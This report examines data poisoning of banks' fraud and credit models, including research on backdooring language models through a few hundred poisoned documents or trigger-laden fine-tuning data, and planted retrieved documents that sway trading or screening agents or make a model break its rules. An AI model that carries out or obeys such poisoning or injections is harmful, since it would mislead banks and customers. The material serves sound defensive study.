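Alparslan's attack is black-box in the sense that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and never sees its predictions. But the attacker must know every feature of the case they are targeting and be able to overwrite records in the bank's table. An employee who records case outcomes and also submits their own application is best placed to do this. An intruder, or someone who maintains the software that assembles the context, could do it too.

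An outsider faces more obstacles. A tabular foundation model removes the wait for retraining, but a record still can't be labelled until its outcome is known. An undisputed card payment may take a month to count as genuine, and a loan has to run its course. An outsider also can't make an exact copy without knowing the features that the bank calculates or buys, and Alparslan didn't test approximate copies.

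The planted row must then get into the context, which may be a small sample of the bank's records. If a bank drew 2,400 rows at random from 100,000 loans, three of them planted, there would be about a 7% chance of including at least one planted loan. If a fraud model's context held 2,000 rows drawn from a day's 68,000 payments, an attacker would need to make about 340 of those payments to get an average of ten into the sample.

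Some systems instead search a larger table for the rows most similar to each new case. An exact copy of that case would always be included, but so would the most similar genuine rows, which could weaken its effect. Alparslan leaves testing the attack's strength in such systems to future work.

For credit, this could make poisoning considerably cheaper. If three suitable records were enough, three loans of €5,000 at 12% would cost €1,800 in interest over a year, compared with €600,000 for the 1,000 loans in the earlier example. The saving depends on the lender retrieving similar rows and on the attacker finding borrowers whose files closely match a future applicant's. The repaid loans would also affect only applicants with nearly identical files, so the attacker would need new loans for each type of victim or accomplice.

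Alparslan notes that data platforms already let companies run these models directly on stored tables, which would make a live context easy to set up. Neither he nor Nassiri and colleagues identify a bank that uses such a model for lending or fraud decisions, so their results show what could go wrong if banks adopt these models but do not measure banks' current exposure.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

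Outsiders can add to a language model's training data by writing public web pages that developers use to train it, and they have more control over those pages than a bank customer has over a payment record. The model learns to predict the next words in a text, so a page's author supplies both the input and the desired answer, and nobody else assigns a label.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to compromise a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase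 and then random words.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

The poisoned models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200. The trigger did not make these models reveal data, follow an attacker's instructions or give an answer the attacker had chosen.

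The result seems to conflict with the rule that a few records have less influence in a larger dataset. A likely explanation is that almost no honest documents contain the trigger phrase, so adding more honest documents doesn't necessarily weaken the model's response to it. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't apply to a bank's model with 30 features, where there are usually many honest payments similar to a planted one.

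The researchers also further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, and then training the model on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

They then fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo (that is, trained them further on examples of a particular task), so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

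That last experiment is the closest to what a thief might want from a bank's model. But the attacker wrote both the requests and the harmful answers. If a bank fine-tuned a model on customer complaints and its staff's replies, a customer would control only the complaint. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker would also need to put the trigger in text the model reads later, such as a payment reference or a letter.

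An attacker who poisons web pages faces other obstacles. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In its account of the study, Anthropic points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into the training data, not writing enough of them. It adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Even if a backdoor like the one in the main experiment reached a bank, the gibberish it produces could disrupt the bank's work but would not get a payment approved.

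### Planted documents in financial research and customer checks

An outsider may not need to influence training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. A planted document can then take effect as soon as the system retrieves it. The attack resembles evasion because the model doesn't change, but one document can affect the answer to every later question for which the system retrieves it. Researchers usually call this poisoning too.

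*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested a language model that made trading decisions from a news feed. The researchers inserted invented events into the feed, such as the overnight arrest of a chief executive. Across 10,000 decisions on 15 real stocks, the false news influenced the model 62% of the time on average. It worked mainly because it contained the same signs of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text can't reliably tell the two apart.

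The experiment simulated trading on historical prices. The agent was designed to treat its feed as reliable, and the test assumed that the attacker's story was already in the feed. A bank that buys news from an established agency would be harder to attack this way than one whose system searches the open web. The bank's loss would also depend on how large a trade the agent can make without approval.

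False documents sometimes get into trusted sources. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of how a single fake article changes language models' forecasts, cites a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon. Someone filed it in May 2015 on EDGAR, the US regulator's official database of company filings, and Avon's shares rose 20%. This was ordinary market manipulation and involved no language model, but it shows that an outsider could place a false document in a source that an automated research system would probably treat as reliable.

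An attacker must get a document into the database, and the system must then select it over genuine ones. Some experiments skip the selection step. According to *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the closest earlier tests of how planted news affects forecasts put the false article directly into the model's prompt, and described the effects without scoring the resulting probabilities. Such tests can show that a false article influences a model's forecast, but not how often the system would retrieve one.

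Planted text can contain instructions as well as false facts. *RUBEN* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's answers to their sources, gives an example from finance. A model is instructed not to give out contact details for financial institutions, because web search results might contain a fraudster's telephone number. Two altered sources together cause a weaker model to break this rule. This single example demonstrates the tool but does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

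Customer checks could be exposed in a similar way. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to search for news that links customers to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a language-model system that retrieves web documents about a person and assesses them. Anyone who can publish a page that the system finds can therefore put text into the check, a route that conventional models for monitoring payments don't offer.

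The paper proposes a screening system but doesn't test an attack on it. The trading results are the nearest evidence, and they may not carry over. A criminal who wants to pass the check normally can't delete a newspaper's report, so they would have to publish pages that lead the model to discount it, for example by suggesting that the report is about someone else with the same name. Falsely accusing an honest customer may be easier, because there may be little other news about them to contradict it. Early European rules referred to "reports in reputable newspapers". A bank that searched only such sources would block many of these attacks, but it would also miss genuine reports published elsewhere.

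## Tests of defences and bank controls

A bank can filter its training data, choose a training method that limits each record's influence, or inspect the finished model. Cinà and colleagues observe that a defence usually works against only one kind of attack, and that researchers have rarely tested defences against attackers who know about them. Most of the research concerns neural networks. Paracha (2026), in a doctoral thesis on poisoning, describes defences for traditional machine learning as underexplored, which is a problem for banks that rely on regressions and tree ensembles.

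### Filtering suspicious records

Outlier filters remove records that look unusual for their label, but poison didn't have to look unusual to do damage in Paladini and colleagues' simulation. Discarding the most unusual 1% of the simulated bank's transfers would have removed about 4,700 genuine ones. It would have removed about one of the thief's 113 transfers if they looked no more unusual than average.

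Some filters correct labels instead of deleting records. A textbook from eCampusOntario describes a version by Paudice and colleagues, in which a record takes the most common label among its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. This assumes that the neighbours' most common label is also right for the record. But a real fraud that imitates a customer's habits will have mostly genuine payments as neighbours, so the filter could relabel it "genuine", as the thief would want.

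Another approach is to judge a record by its effect on the model. The bank trains one model with the record and one without it, then compares their errors on a test set it trusts:

$$\Delta_i = E_V(D \cup \{i\}) - E_V(D)$$

$D$ is the existing training data, $i$ is the new record and $E_V$ is the error on the trusted test set $V$. If $\Delta_i$ is above some limit, the bank rejects the record. This works only if $V$ has correct labels and contains frauds like the ones the attacker is planning, and if a single record has a measurable effect on $E_V$.

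A bank with 68,000 payments a day can't refit its model for each one, so it would have to test records in batches, which mix poison with honest data. Targeted poison also barely changes the average error. If $V$ contains 200 frauds and only two resemble the thief's, a model that no longer detects that type will have a detection rate just one percentage point lower. Paladini and colleagues raise a related objection to using TRIM against their attack. The poisoning may be so slow that the bank would have to let many frauds through before it could see a drop in performance.

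Some training methods limit how much any one record can change the model's parameters. According to Cinà and colleagues, this defence relies on poisoned records having more influence than clean ones. In fraud detection, the opposite could easily be true. A planted payment that looks genuine and is labelled "genuine" matches what the model already predicts, so it changes the parameters very little. A correctly labelled fraud that looks genuine changes them a lot, so the limit would mainly reduce the influence of the examples the bank most needs.

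Tests on a finished model mostly look for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a method that Cinà and colleagues describe, searches for a small change to the input that moves cases from one class to another, because in a backdoored model this change tends to be unusually simple. To run the test, the bank needs the model's parameters and a small batch of clean data. An attacker who knows about the test can make the trigger harder to find by also planting correctly labelled records that contain it.

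### Training many models on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Use a fixed formula to assign each record to one of $k$ parts, based only on the record's own contents.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each model one vote on every new case.

Adding a record changes only one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose a bank trains 251 models, and 161 of them classify a payment as fraud while 90 classify it as genuine. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the number of poisoned records that the decision is certain to survive is

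$$\left\lfloor \frac{161-90}{2} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 35.5 \rfloor = 35$$

Each poisoned record can change at most one of the 251 votes. If "fraud" initially wins by 161 to 90, it still wins by 126 to 125 after 35 votes change, but a 36th change could reverse the decision. Even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 125 poisoned records.

The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows and however well they design the records. But an altered record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so this decision would be certain to survive only 17 altered records. The guarantee is also only that the poison won't change the decision, so if the clean models would have missed a fraud, the poisoned ones may miss it too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the protection to backdoors, on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't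 fool models trained on clean data, so the guarantee doesn't cover evasion.

A fraud ring can exceed the limit because the guarantee counts records, not people. The thief in Paladini and colleagues' black-box tests planted between 55 and 113 transfers, which is already more than 35. If $m$ records fall into the parts at random, the expected number of models they reach is

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m\right)$$

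With 251 models, 55 records would reach about 49 models and 113 would reach about 91. Those would include about 32 and 58, respectively, of the 161 models voting "fraud". The thief would need to change 36 of the "fraud" votes, so the smaller attack would probably fail, although the guarantee no longer covers it. The larger attack would succeed if it changed the votes of 36 of the 58 models.

Another difficulty is that one planted transfer also changes the totals and averages in the customer's later records, so it can affect several parts of the data. A bank could avoid this by keeping all of a customer's records in the same part. The 30 hijacked accounts in the simulation could then change at most 30 votes, so the 161–90 decision would be safe. This adaptation follows from the logic of the guarantee, but Levine and Feizi didn't test it. It would fail if some features combined data from several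 customers, or if a ring controlled hundreds of accounts.

The method costs accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on images of digits, everyday objects and traffic signs:

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned records that at least half of test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
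| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None (the vote is right on fewer than half) |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models increased protection on the digits with a small loss of accuracy, but it reduced both protection and accuracy on the harder images, because weak models disagree and the margins shrink.

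Fraud detection may well behave like the harder images. If the Milan bank's data were split into 251 parts, each model would train on about 1,900 transfers, about 19 of them fraudulent. In the earlier example of 940 frauds in 470,000 payments, the same split would leave each model with fewer than four frauds on average.

A second version of the method lets every model learn from all the inputs, but only from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on 89.0% of the object images, and for at least half of the images it would stay right even if 392 labels were changed. This version assumes that the attacker can change only labels, so it might help against false disputes, but not against a thief who adds new payments.

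*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the earlier guarantee by reusing each record in several models, but the underlying drawback remains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this method and the earlier one both come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from small samples. So a cleverer way of dividing the data probably won't give a bank a much better guarantee.

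Equal voting can also be expensive in itself. *FraudBench* (Maniscalchi, 2022–23) compared fraud detectors on real Italian transfers with artificial frauds added. In the hardest scenario, an attacker kept targeting whichever detector was performing best. Losses were about €20.5 million with a simple majority vote and about €5.1 million with a vote that gave more weight to reliable detectors. This doesn't test Levine and Feizi's method, because the detectors used different algorithms and weren't trained on separate parts of the data. But weighting the votes in that method would weaken its guarantee, since one poisoned record could then change a vote that counts for more than the others.

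### Six defences against two attacks

A 2025 benchmark from the Politecnico di Milano used real transactions from an Italian bank to test six defences against two poisoning attacks, one "feature-based" and the other "optimisation-based". The table shows how much the most successful defences reduced the amount stolen.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Defence | Reduction in money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
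| Feature-based | Average of all levels | Hardening techniques with a neural network | 28% |
| Feature-based | Black-box | Hardening techniques with a neural network | Up to 47% |
| Feature-based | Grey-box | De-Pois | 28% |
| Feature-based | White-box | Region-based classifier | 23% |
| Optimisation-based | Average of all levels | Rad-X | 56% |
| Optimisation-based | Black-box | Rad-X | 96% |
| Optimisation-based | Grey-box | Rad-X | Almost 100% |
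| Optimisation-based | White-box | Rad-X | 13% |

(De-Pois looks for training records on which a model built from trusted data would disagree. A region-based classifier takes a vote over slightly altered copies of each new case.)

The best defence depended on the attack, which makes it hard for a bank to choose one if it doesn't know which attack to expect. Rad-X nearly eliminated losses from the optimisation-based attack when the attacker had limited knowledge, but it wasn't the best defence against the feature-based attack. Its results at the three levels of attacker knowledge average nearly 70%, so the overall figure of 56% presumably covers a different set of tests.

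The smaller reductions may be partly due to chance. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, the choice of victims alone could apparently lower average losses by 19%, so reductions of 23% or 28% aren't far outside normal variation, especially for the best of six defences. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 96% reduction. Even so, a defence could score well by blocking the first theft without making the training data any cleaner.

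### Controls that banks already use

Many banks have procedures that could interrupt poisoning, although they introduced them for other reasons. The evidence that these work against poisoning is thin.

| Control | Attack step it interrupts | Closest test against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Customers report fraud | A theft enters the training data as "genuine" | None; Paladini and colleagues assume that victims never report |
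| Investigators confirm labels | A false label survives | No direct test |
| The bank waits before using new data | The model learns from a theft before anyone discovers it | Paladini and colleagues vary how often the bank refits, but not how long it waits |
| The bank compares the new model with an older, frozen one | A poisoned model goes into use | No direct test; De-Pois uses a similar comparison on training records |
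| The bank monitors each customer segment | Targeted damage stays hidden in the overall average | No direct test |
| The bank limits repeated applications or payments | The attacker probes the model or plants many records | Paladini and colleagues block an account after one flagged transfer |

Customer reports are probably the most valuable of these. If 90% of victims complained before the bank trained on their payments, only about 11 of the 113 thefts in the largest simulated attack would keep a false label, and the other 102 would train the detector to recognise the thief. Reports don't help when the attackers pay from their own accounts or those of recruits, since nobody complains.

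Investigators could help more if they checked some random payments as well as the most suspicious ones. The simulated bank processed about 170,000 transfers in two months. If its staff had phoned customers about ten random transfers a day, they would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the 113 thefts. With 100 calls a day, the chance rises to about 98%. One confirmed theft could also lead them to others that used the same receiving account. At a bank with 68,000 payments a day, though, 100 daily calls would give only about a 15% chance.

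Waiting longer before training gives customers time to complain and the bank time to investigate, but it also delays learning about new kinds of fraud. A bank can avoid some of this delay by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only the undisputed payments. If the simulated bank had held those back for eight weeks, none of the thief's records would have been used to train the detector before the attack ended, so the thief could not have poisoned it but could still have evaded it.

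To detect poisoning, the bank would compare the new model with an older one and look for payments that the old model flags and the new one accepts. The old model's training data must predate the attack, so comparing each version with last week's may miss a slow change. The thief's first transfers got past the old model too, so the comparison would reveal the attack only once the thief tried something that the old model would have caught. Legitimate changes in customer behaviour also cause disagreements. If the models disagreed on 1% of 68,000 daily payments, investigators would have 680 cases to check.

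Monitoring each customer segment separately makes targeted damage easier to see, since 30 victims are 0.05% of the simulated bank's customers but 3% of a segment of 1,000. However, if the bank measures performance with the same labels it trains on, it counts a missed theft as a correctly approved payment, and the poisoned model appears to perform well. The bank therefore needs labels from another source, such as random checks, or a warning sign that doesn't depend on labels, such as a sudden fall in alerts.

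Limits on applications make it harder to learn about a credit model through repeated queries. They do less against planted records, because a fraud ring can spread its loans over many people. The simulated bank's rule of blocking an account after one flagged transfer was already very strict, but it didn't prevent large losses.

Cinà and colleagues also recommend access controls and audit trails. Access controls stop unauthorised staff from editing training data, but they can't keep out an ordinary customer's payments. An audit trail is more useful against outsiders, because if the bank knows which account and device produced each record, it can remove an exposed fraud ring's records and refit the model.

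### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how the systems work, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. This could apply to a lending model that learns only from the loans it approved.

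Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a specific defence or test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's requirements. It is unclear whether a borrower who takes out and repays real loans in order to mislead a lender's model counts as an unauthorised outsider exploiting a vulnerability.

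Annex III of the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act's duty to guard against poisoning therefore covers credit models but not fraud models, which an outsider can reach more easily. Fraud models remain subject to the EU's general rules on banks' IT security.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cobalt gives the same date for creditworthiness assessment. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that routine retraining doesn't change the design, in which case an existing credit model might stay outside the rules for years.

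The main US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes, monitoring models in use and having independent experts challenge them. It also mentions benchmarking against other models and checking models bought from suppliers. These practices overlap with several of the controls above, but the guidance's sections on developing, validating and monitoring models don't mention data poisoning.

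The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover language-model systems for research or customer checks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. According to the bulletin, the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the new guidance excludes.

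## Incident records, surveys and supervisors' assessments

A news search found no confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a bank's model. The first of its ten results was ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, an explainer that cites laboratory studies such as the one by Souly and colleagues. The search didn't cover incident databases or enforcement records, so it would have missed any case that appears only there. Two publications claim that attackers have poisoned real fraud-detection systems, but neither gives enough detail to check the claim.

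### Two claims that can't be traced

Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector*, write that attackers manipulated a financial institution's fraud-detection training data, and that its system then approved fraudulent transactions. They don't name the institution, date the attack, state any loss or describe how the attackers reached the data.

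The claim appears twice in nearly the same words, both times without a citation. It first comes at the end of a list of attack types that Kovačević and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Koball and colleagues, but they don't say whether the example also comes from that paper. The second time, it directly follows a scenario they call hypothetical, so it may have started as an illustration. Even if the attack was real, it may not have been a black-box attack. "Manipulated" could mean that a customer planted payments, but it fits at least as well with an employee or intruder editing the records.

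Ganda, a technology consultant in Sydney, writes in the web page *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning* that poisoning affects 23% of production machine learning systems every year, and that financial firms lose an average of $340 million a year through corrupted fraud and credit models. The page credits both figures to IBM, but its source list gives only "IBM - AI Security Report 2024", with no sample size or definition of an affected system, so readers cannot check the 23%.

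The figure is also hard to believe. If poisoning affected a random 23% of systems each year, a bank with ten models would have a 93% chance each year of having at least one poisoned model. Someone must also have detected the attacks to count them, so confirmed cases should be easy to find.

Ganda describes one case in detail. In March 2024, according to the page, Microsoft discovered that attackers had put 340,000 poisoned transaction records into its Azure fraud-detection system over six months. This supposedly cut the system's accuracy from 94% to 67% and let through $12 million of fraud. The page cites a Microsoft blog post, again by title and year only. The sums look odd for a theft, since they come to about $35 per poisoned record, and an outsider who had to make a real transaction to plant each record could easily have spent more than that.

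The page also repeats the same few numbers in unrelated claims. The figure 340 appears in the 340,000 records, the $340 million and the 340 measures of model behaviour that Microsoft supposedly monitors. The figure 23 appears in the 23% of systems, the 23% rise in the poisoned model's confidence scores, and the 23 compromised models that financial institutions found in 2024 by scanning more than 2,300. Independent measurements would be unlikely to match like this. The scan would also imply that about 1% of the scanned models were compromised, although it looked only for backdoors.

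### Where outsiders can write freely

Poisoning is much better documented outside finance. Vassilev and colleagues give examples involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. The best-known chatbot case is Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch on Twitter in 2016 because users had got it to post abuse.

Recommendation systems face the same problem on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) says that manipulation of these systems is common on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Netflix. It takes no technical skill, because many online services sell likes, followers, views and reviews. Some of this is closer to evasion than to poisoning, since a bought like may raise one video's ranking without changing how the model treats any other.

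These write paths are open because a record costs almost nothing to submit, an account usually requires no proof of identity, and the sender also supplies something close to a label. A person who clicks "like" or reports a message as spam tells the system directly what to learn. A bank's customer normally has none of these advantages.

Help Net Security discusses an online shop's model that predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. An attacker who poses as many customers can choose the training labels by paying for some orders and not for others. A borrower can do the same by repaying some loans and defaulting on others, but orders are cheaper than loans and the shop learns the outcome sooner. The example comes from an experiment, so it doesn't show that fraudsters have attacked shops in this way.

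Even where people openly sell manipulation, the damage it does is hard to measure. Help Net Security notes that users or society generally bear the damage, and that most platforms address possible corruption of their models only when lawmakers or regulators force them to. A bank has a stronger reason to investigate because it often bears the loss itself.

### False records in credit files

Some frauds already put false records into data that lenders share. In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal combines real and invented personal details to create a fictitious person, builds a credit history in that name, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. In a false dispute, a borrower tells a credit agency that a genuine debt isn't theirs, perhaps by claiming to be a victim of identity theft, hoping the agency will delete it.

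Both frauds use a write path open to outsiders, but each targets one person's file. Whether they also change a trained model depends on how many people commit them and what data the lender trains on. Suppose a lender's training data covers 10,000 borrowers. When they applied, 9,000 had a clean credit file, and 4% of them later defaulted. The other 1,000 had an earlier default on file, and 20% of them defaulted again. Now suppose 50 people in the riskier group had got their earlier default deleted before they applied, but still defaulted at the same 20% rate.

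| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file, no false disputes | 9,000 | 360 | 4.00% |
| Clean file, with 50 false disputes | 9,050 | 370 | 4.09% |
| Earlier default, no false disputes | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Earlier default, with 50 false disputes | 950 | 190 | 20% |

The model's risk estimate barely changes for applicants with clean files, but it falls from 20% to 4% for each of the 50, so nearly all of the benefit comes from evasion. The false disputes don't change the labels, because the lender still knows which of its own borrowers failed to repay.

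Synthetic identities affect labels more directly. While the criminal is building up the credit history, each small loan that the invented person repays may enter a model's training data as "repaid". But the final default, like any deliberate default, has the opposite effect and makes the next synthetic identity harder to use. It could also hurt honest people with short credit histories, whose records may look similar.

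Evidence that someone had poisoned a model would therefore have to show that the lender's decisions about other applicants had changed. A count of synthetic identities or false disputes, however large, would not show this.

### Attacks that banks report now

Fraudsters learn from banks' decisions. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, Andries Maritz of Entersekt, a company that sells authentication systems to banks, describes automated attacks that probe a bank's login and payment controls, observe whether each attempt succeeds or gets flagged, and then concentrate on the weakest control. A poisoning attacker would need this kind of black-box access, but Maritz describes criminals using it to evade existing controls, not to poison a model.

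Planning a poisoning attack would take more than finding a weak control, and it may be getting harder as fraud detectors use more parameters. *У Solidity розповіли, чому антифрод не може працювати вічно* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial site Minfin, reports figures from the head of anti-fraud at Solidity, a company that installs fraud-detection systems in banks. He says that projects now assess each payment on 300, 500 or sometimes 700 parameters, up from 50 to 100 five to seven years ago. Paladini and colleagues' simulated detectors used at most 34. Many of the extra parameters probably overlap, but in Suciu and colleagues' malware experiments, not knowing the features hurt the attacker more than any other gap in knowledge.

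Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports an investigation by the security company Straiker into a campaign against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The attackers allegedly used AI agents to collect passwords and customer data and to get into bank accounts. Nobody has independently verified the findings across all the alleged targets, and the attackers may not have breached every organisation counted. They allegedly aimed to steal money and data, which did not require corrupting a model.

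### A forecast from companies that sell security

Some security companies expect poisoning to become a regular part of attacks on banks. Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), a Russian newspaper's survey of security companies with comments from banks, gives several forecasts for 2026:

| Who made the forecast | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cross Technologies, a security company | AI systems will be a main or additional route in 5–7% of attacks on large banks |
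| Spikatel, a security company | 5–10% of attacks on banks' IT systems will involve weaknesses in AI |
| A security executive at the bank Dom.RF | Up to 10% of targeted attacks on banks will affect AI systems in some way |

Cross Technologies expects the main tactics to be data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker words a request so that a language model ignores its restrictions. It doesn't give each tactic's share of the attacks, so the percentages set at most an upper limit on poisoning, including poisoning by insiders and intruders.

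Another security company, Informzashchita, counted about 1,070 successful attacks on Russia's financial sector in 2025. If the same number succeeded in 2026 and 5–10% of them involved AI, that would be roughly 54 to 107 attacks involving AI. This estimate is rough because Informzashchita's count of successful attacks also includes those on exchanges and small lenders, while the forecasts are for attempted attacks on banks.

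Kommersant names no cases of poisoning, and the security companies benefit commercially if banks worry about attacks on AI. Darya Lavrova, an analyst at the security company Positive Technologies, says in the same article that experts don't yet expect mass attacks on AI systems, because these take several stages, a lot of time and high skill. Social engineering, malware and software flaws still work and take less effort. Her more cautious view may deserve more weight because it goes against that commercial interest.

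The article also shows that a survey of expectations reveals little about incidents. A security manager may worry about poisoning without having seen it, and a bank whose model was poisoned may truthfully answer that it has seen no attack. A survey would produce a useful number only if it asked how each bank had checked for poisoning.

### Supervisors' warnings in 2026

Financial supervisors issued many warnings about AI in 2026, but most concerned criminals using AI to break into banks' computers. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives the fullest account. The board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, is concerned that the newest models can find unknown software flaws and write the code to exploit them. It reports that this cuts the time between the first use of a flaw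 and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours.

The European Systemic Risk Board illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios. In one, criminals steal from small banks and cryptocurrency firms; in another, foreign intelligence services spy inside large banks; and in the third, a hostile state disrupts payment systems. None involves corrupted training data. The spying scenario comes closest, because the intruders stay undetected inside most large banks' systems. They might be able to relabel past frauds, but that would not be a black-box attack.

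British authorities have concentrated on the same threat:

- In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement on resilience to attacks that use frontier AI. It covers the management of outside software, access controls and rapid recovery.
- In July, the Bank of England described AI as a growing threat to financial stability. According to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, it gave two reasons: investors' heavy bets on AI and banks' greater vulnerability to cyberattacks.
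- The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) links newer models' ability to complete long tasks to their ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, took a similar position in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports that Bailey, who chairs the board, expects frontier AI to increase the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. The board also wants firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal" (onto empty machines), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. This would help a bank whose training data had been wiped or visibly damaged, but it would do much less against planted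 payments that looked normal, because the bank would have copied them into its backups.

*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. It recommends that institutions quickly start using the same models to review their code and fix flaws. This can remove flaws that an intruder would use to reach a fraud table, but it can't reveal that a customer's undisputed payment was a theft, because the software handled that payment as its designers intended.

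Supervisors have dealt separately with how banks build and use their own models. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked for comments on 12 proposed practices for adopting AI, which cover governance, development and deployment. Guidance on protecting training data would fit better among these practices than in a warning about hackers.

Mint's *How AI-driven cyberattacks are targeting India's financial sector* describes two documents that India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published at about the same time. An advisory of 4 November 2026 reports a real campaign in which attackers used AI tools to get into the interfaces that banks and payment companies use to send money. The attackers sometimes tried very small transfers first to see whether unauthorised payments would go through. The other document, a set of guidelines for auditing AI systems, lists data poisoning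 as a possible risk that audits of generative AI should address, not as an event that has been reported.

Better hacking tools could still make poisoning more common by giving more criminals direct access to training data. They wouldn't help much with the obstacles a black-box attacker faces, such as waiting for labels and paying for real transactions.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A poisoned fraud model would miss more fraud than before, but almost every fraud model does so as it ages. In Minfin, Solidity's head of anti-fraud describes a client bank where fraud fell several-fold within six months of installing a new system. Three months later, fraud was rising fast again and the bank needed new models. He says fraudsters work out where a bank blocks their payments, then invent new methods or move to another bank for a while.

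That is probably right, although his company profits when banks keep updating their defences. But planted records could have produced the same rise. The bank couldn't tell from its fraud losses alone which had caused the rise, and might see no reason to investigate.

A bank's routine tests might not reveal the cause either. The platform that Solidity installs lets a bank test a new model on three to six months of past payments before using it. Any false labels on those payments would distort the result.

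Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal commentary from Nigeria, points out that stale or badly labelled data isn't poisoning unless somebody manipulated it deliberately, and that the two problems call for different investigations. To confirm an attack, a bank would therefore have to find the suspect records, show that someone had planted them deliberately, and refit the model without them to see whether its decisions changed.

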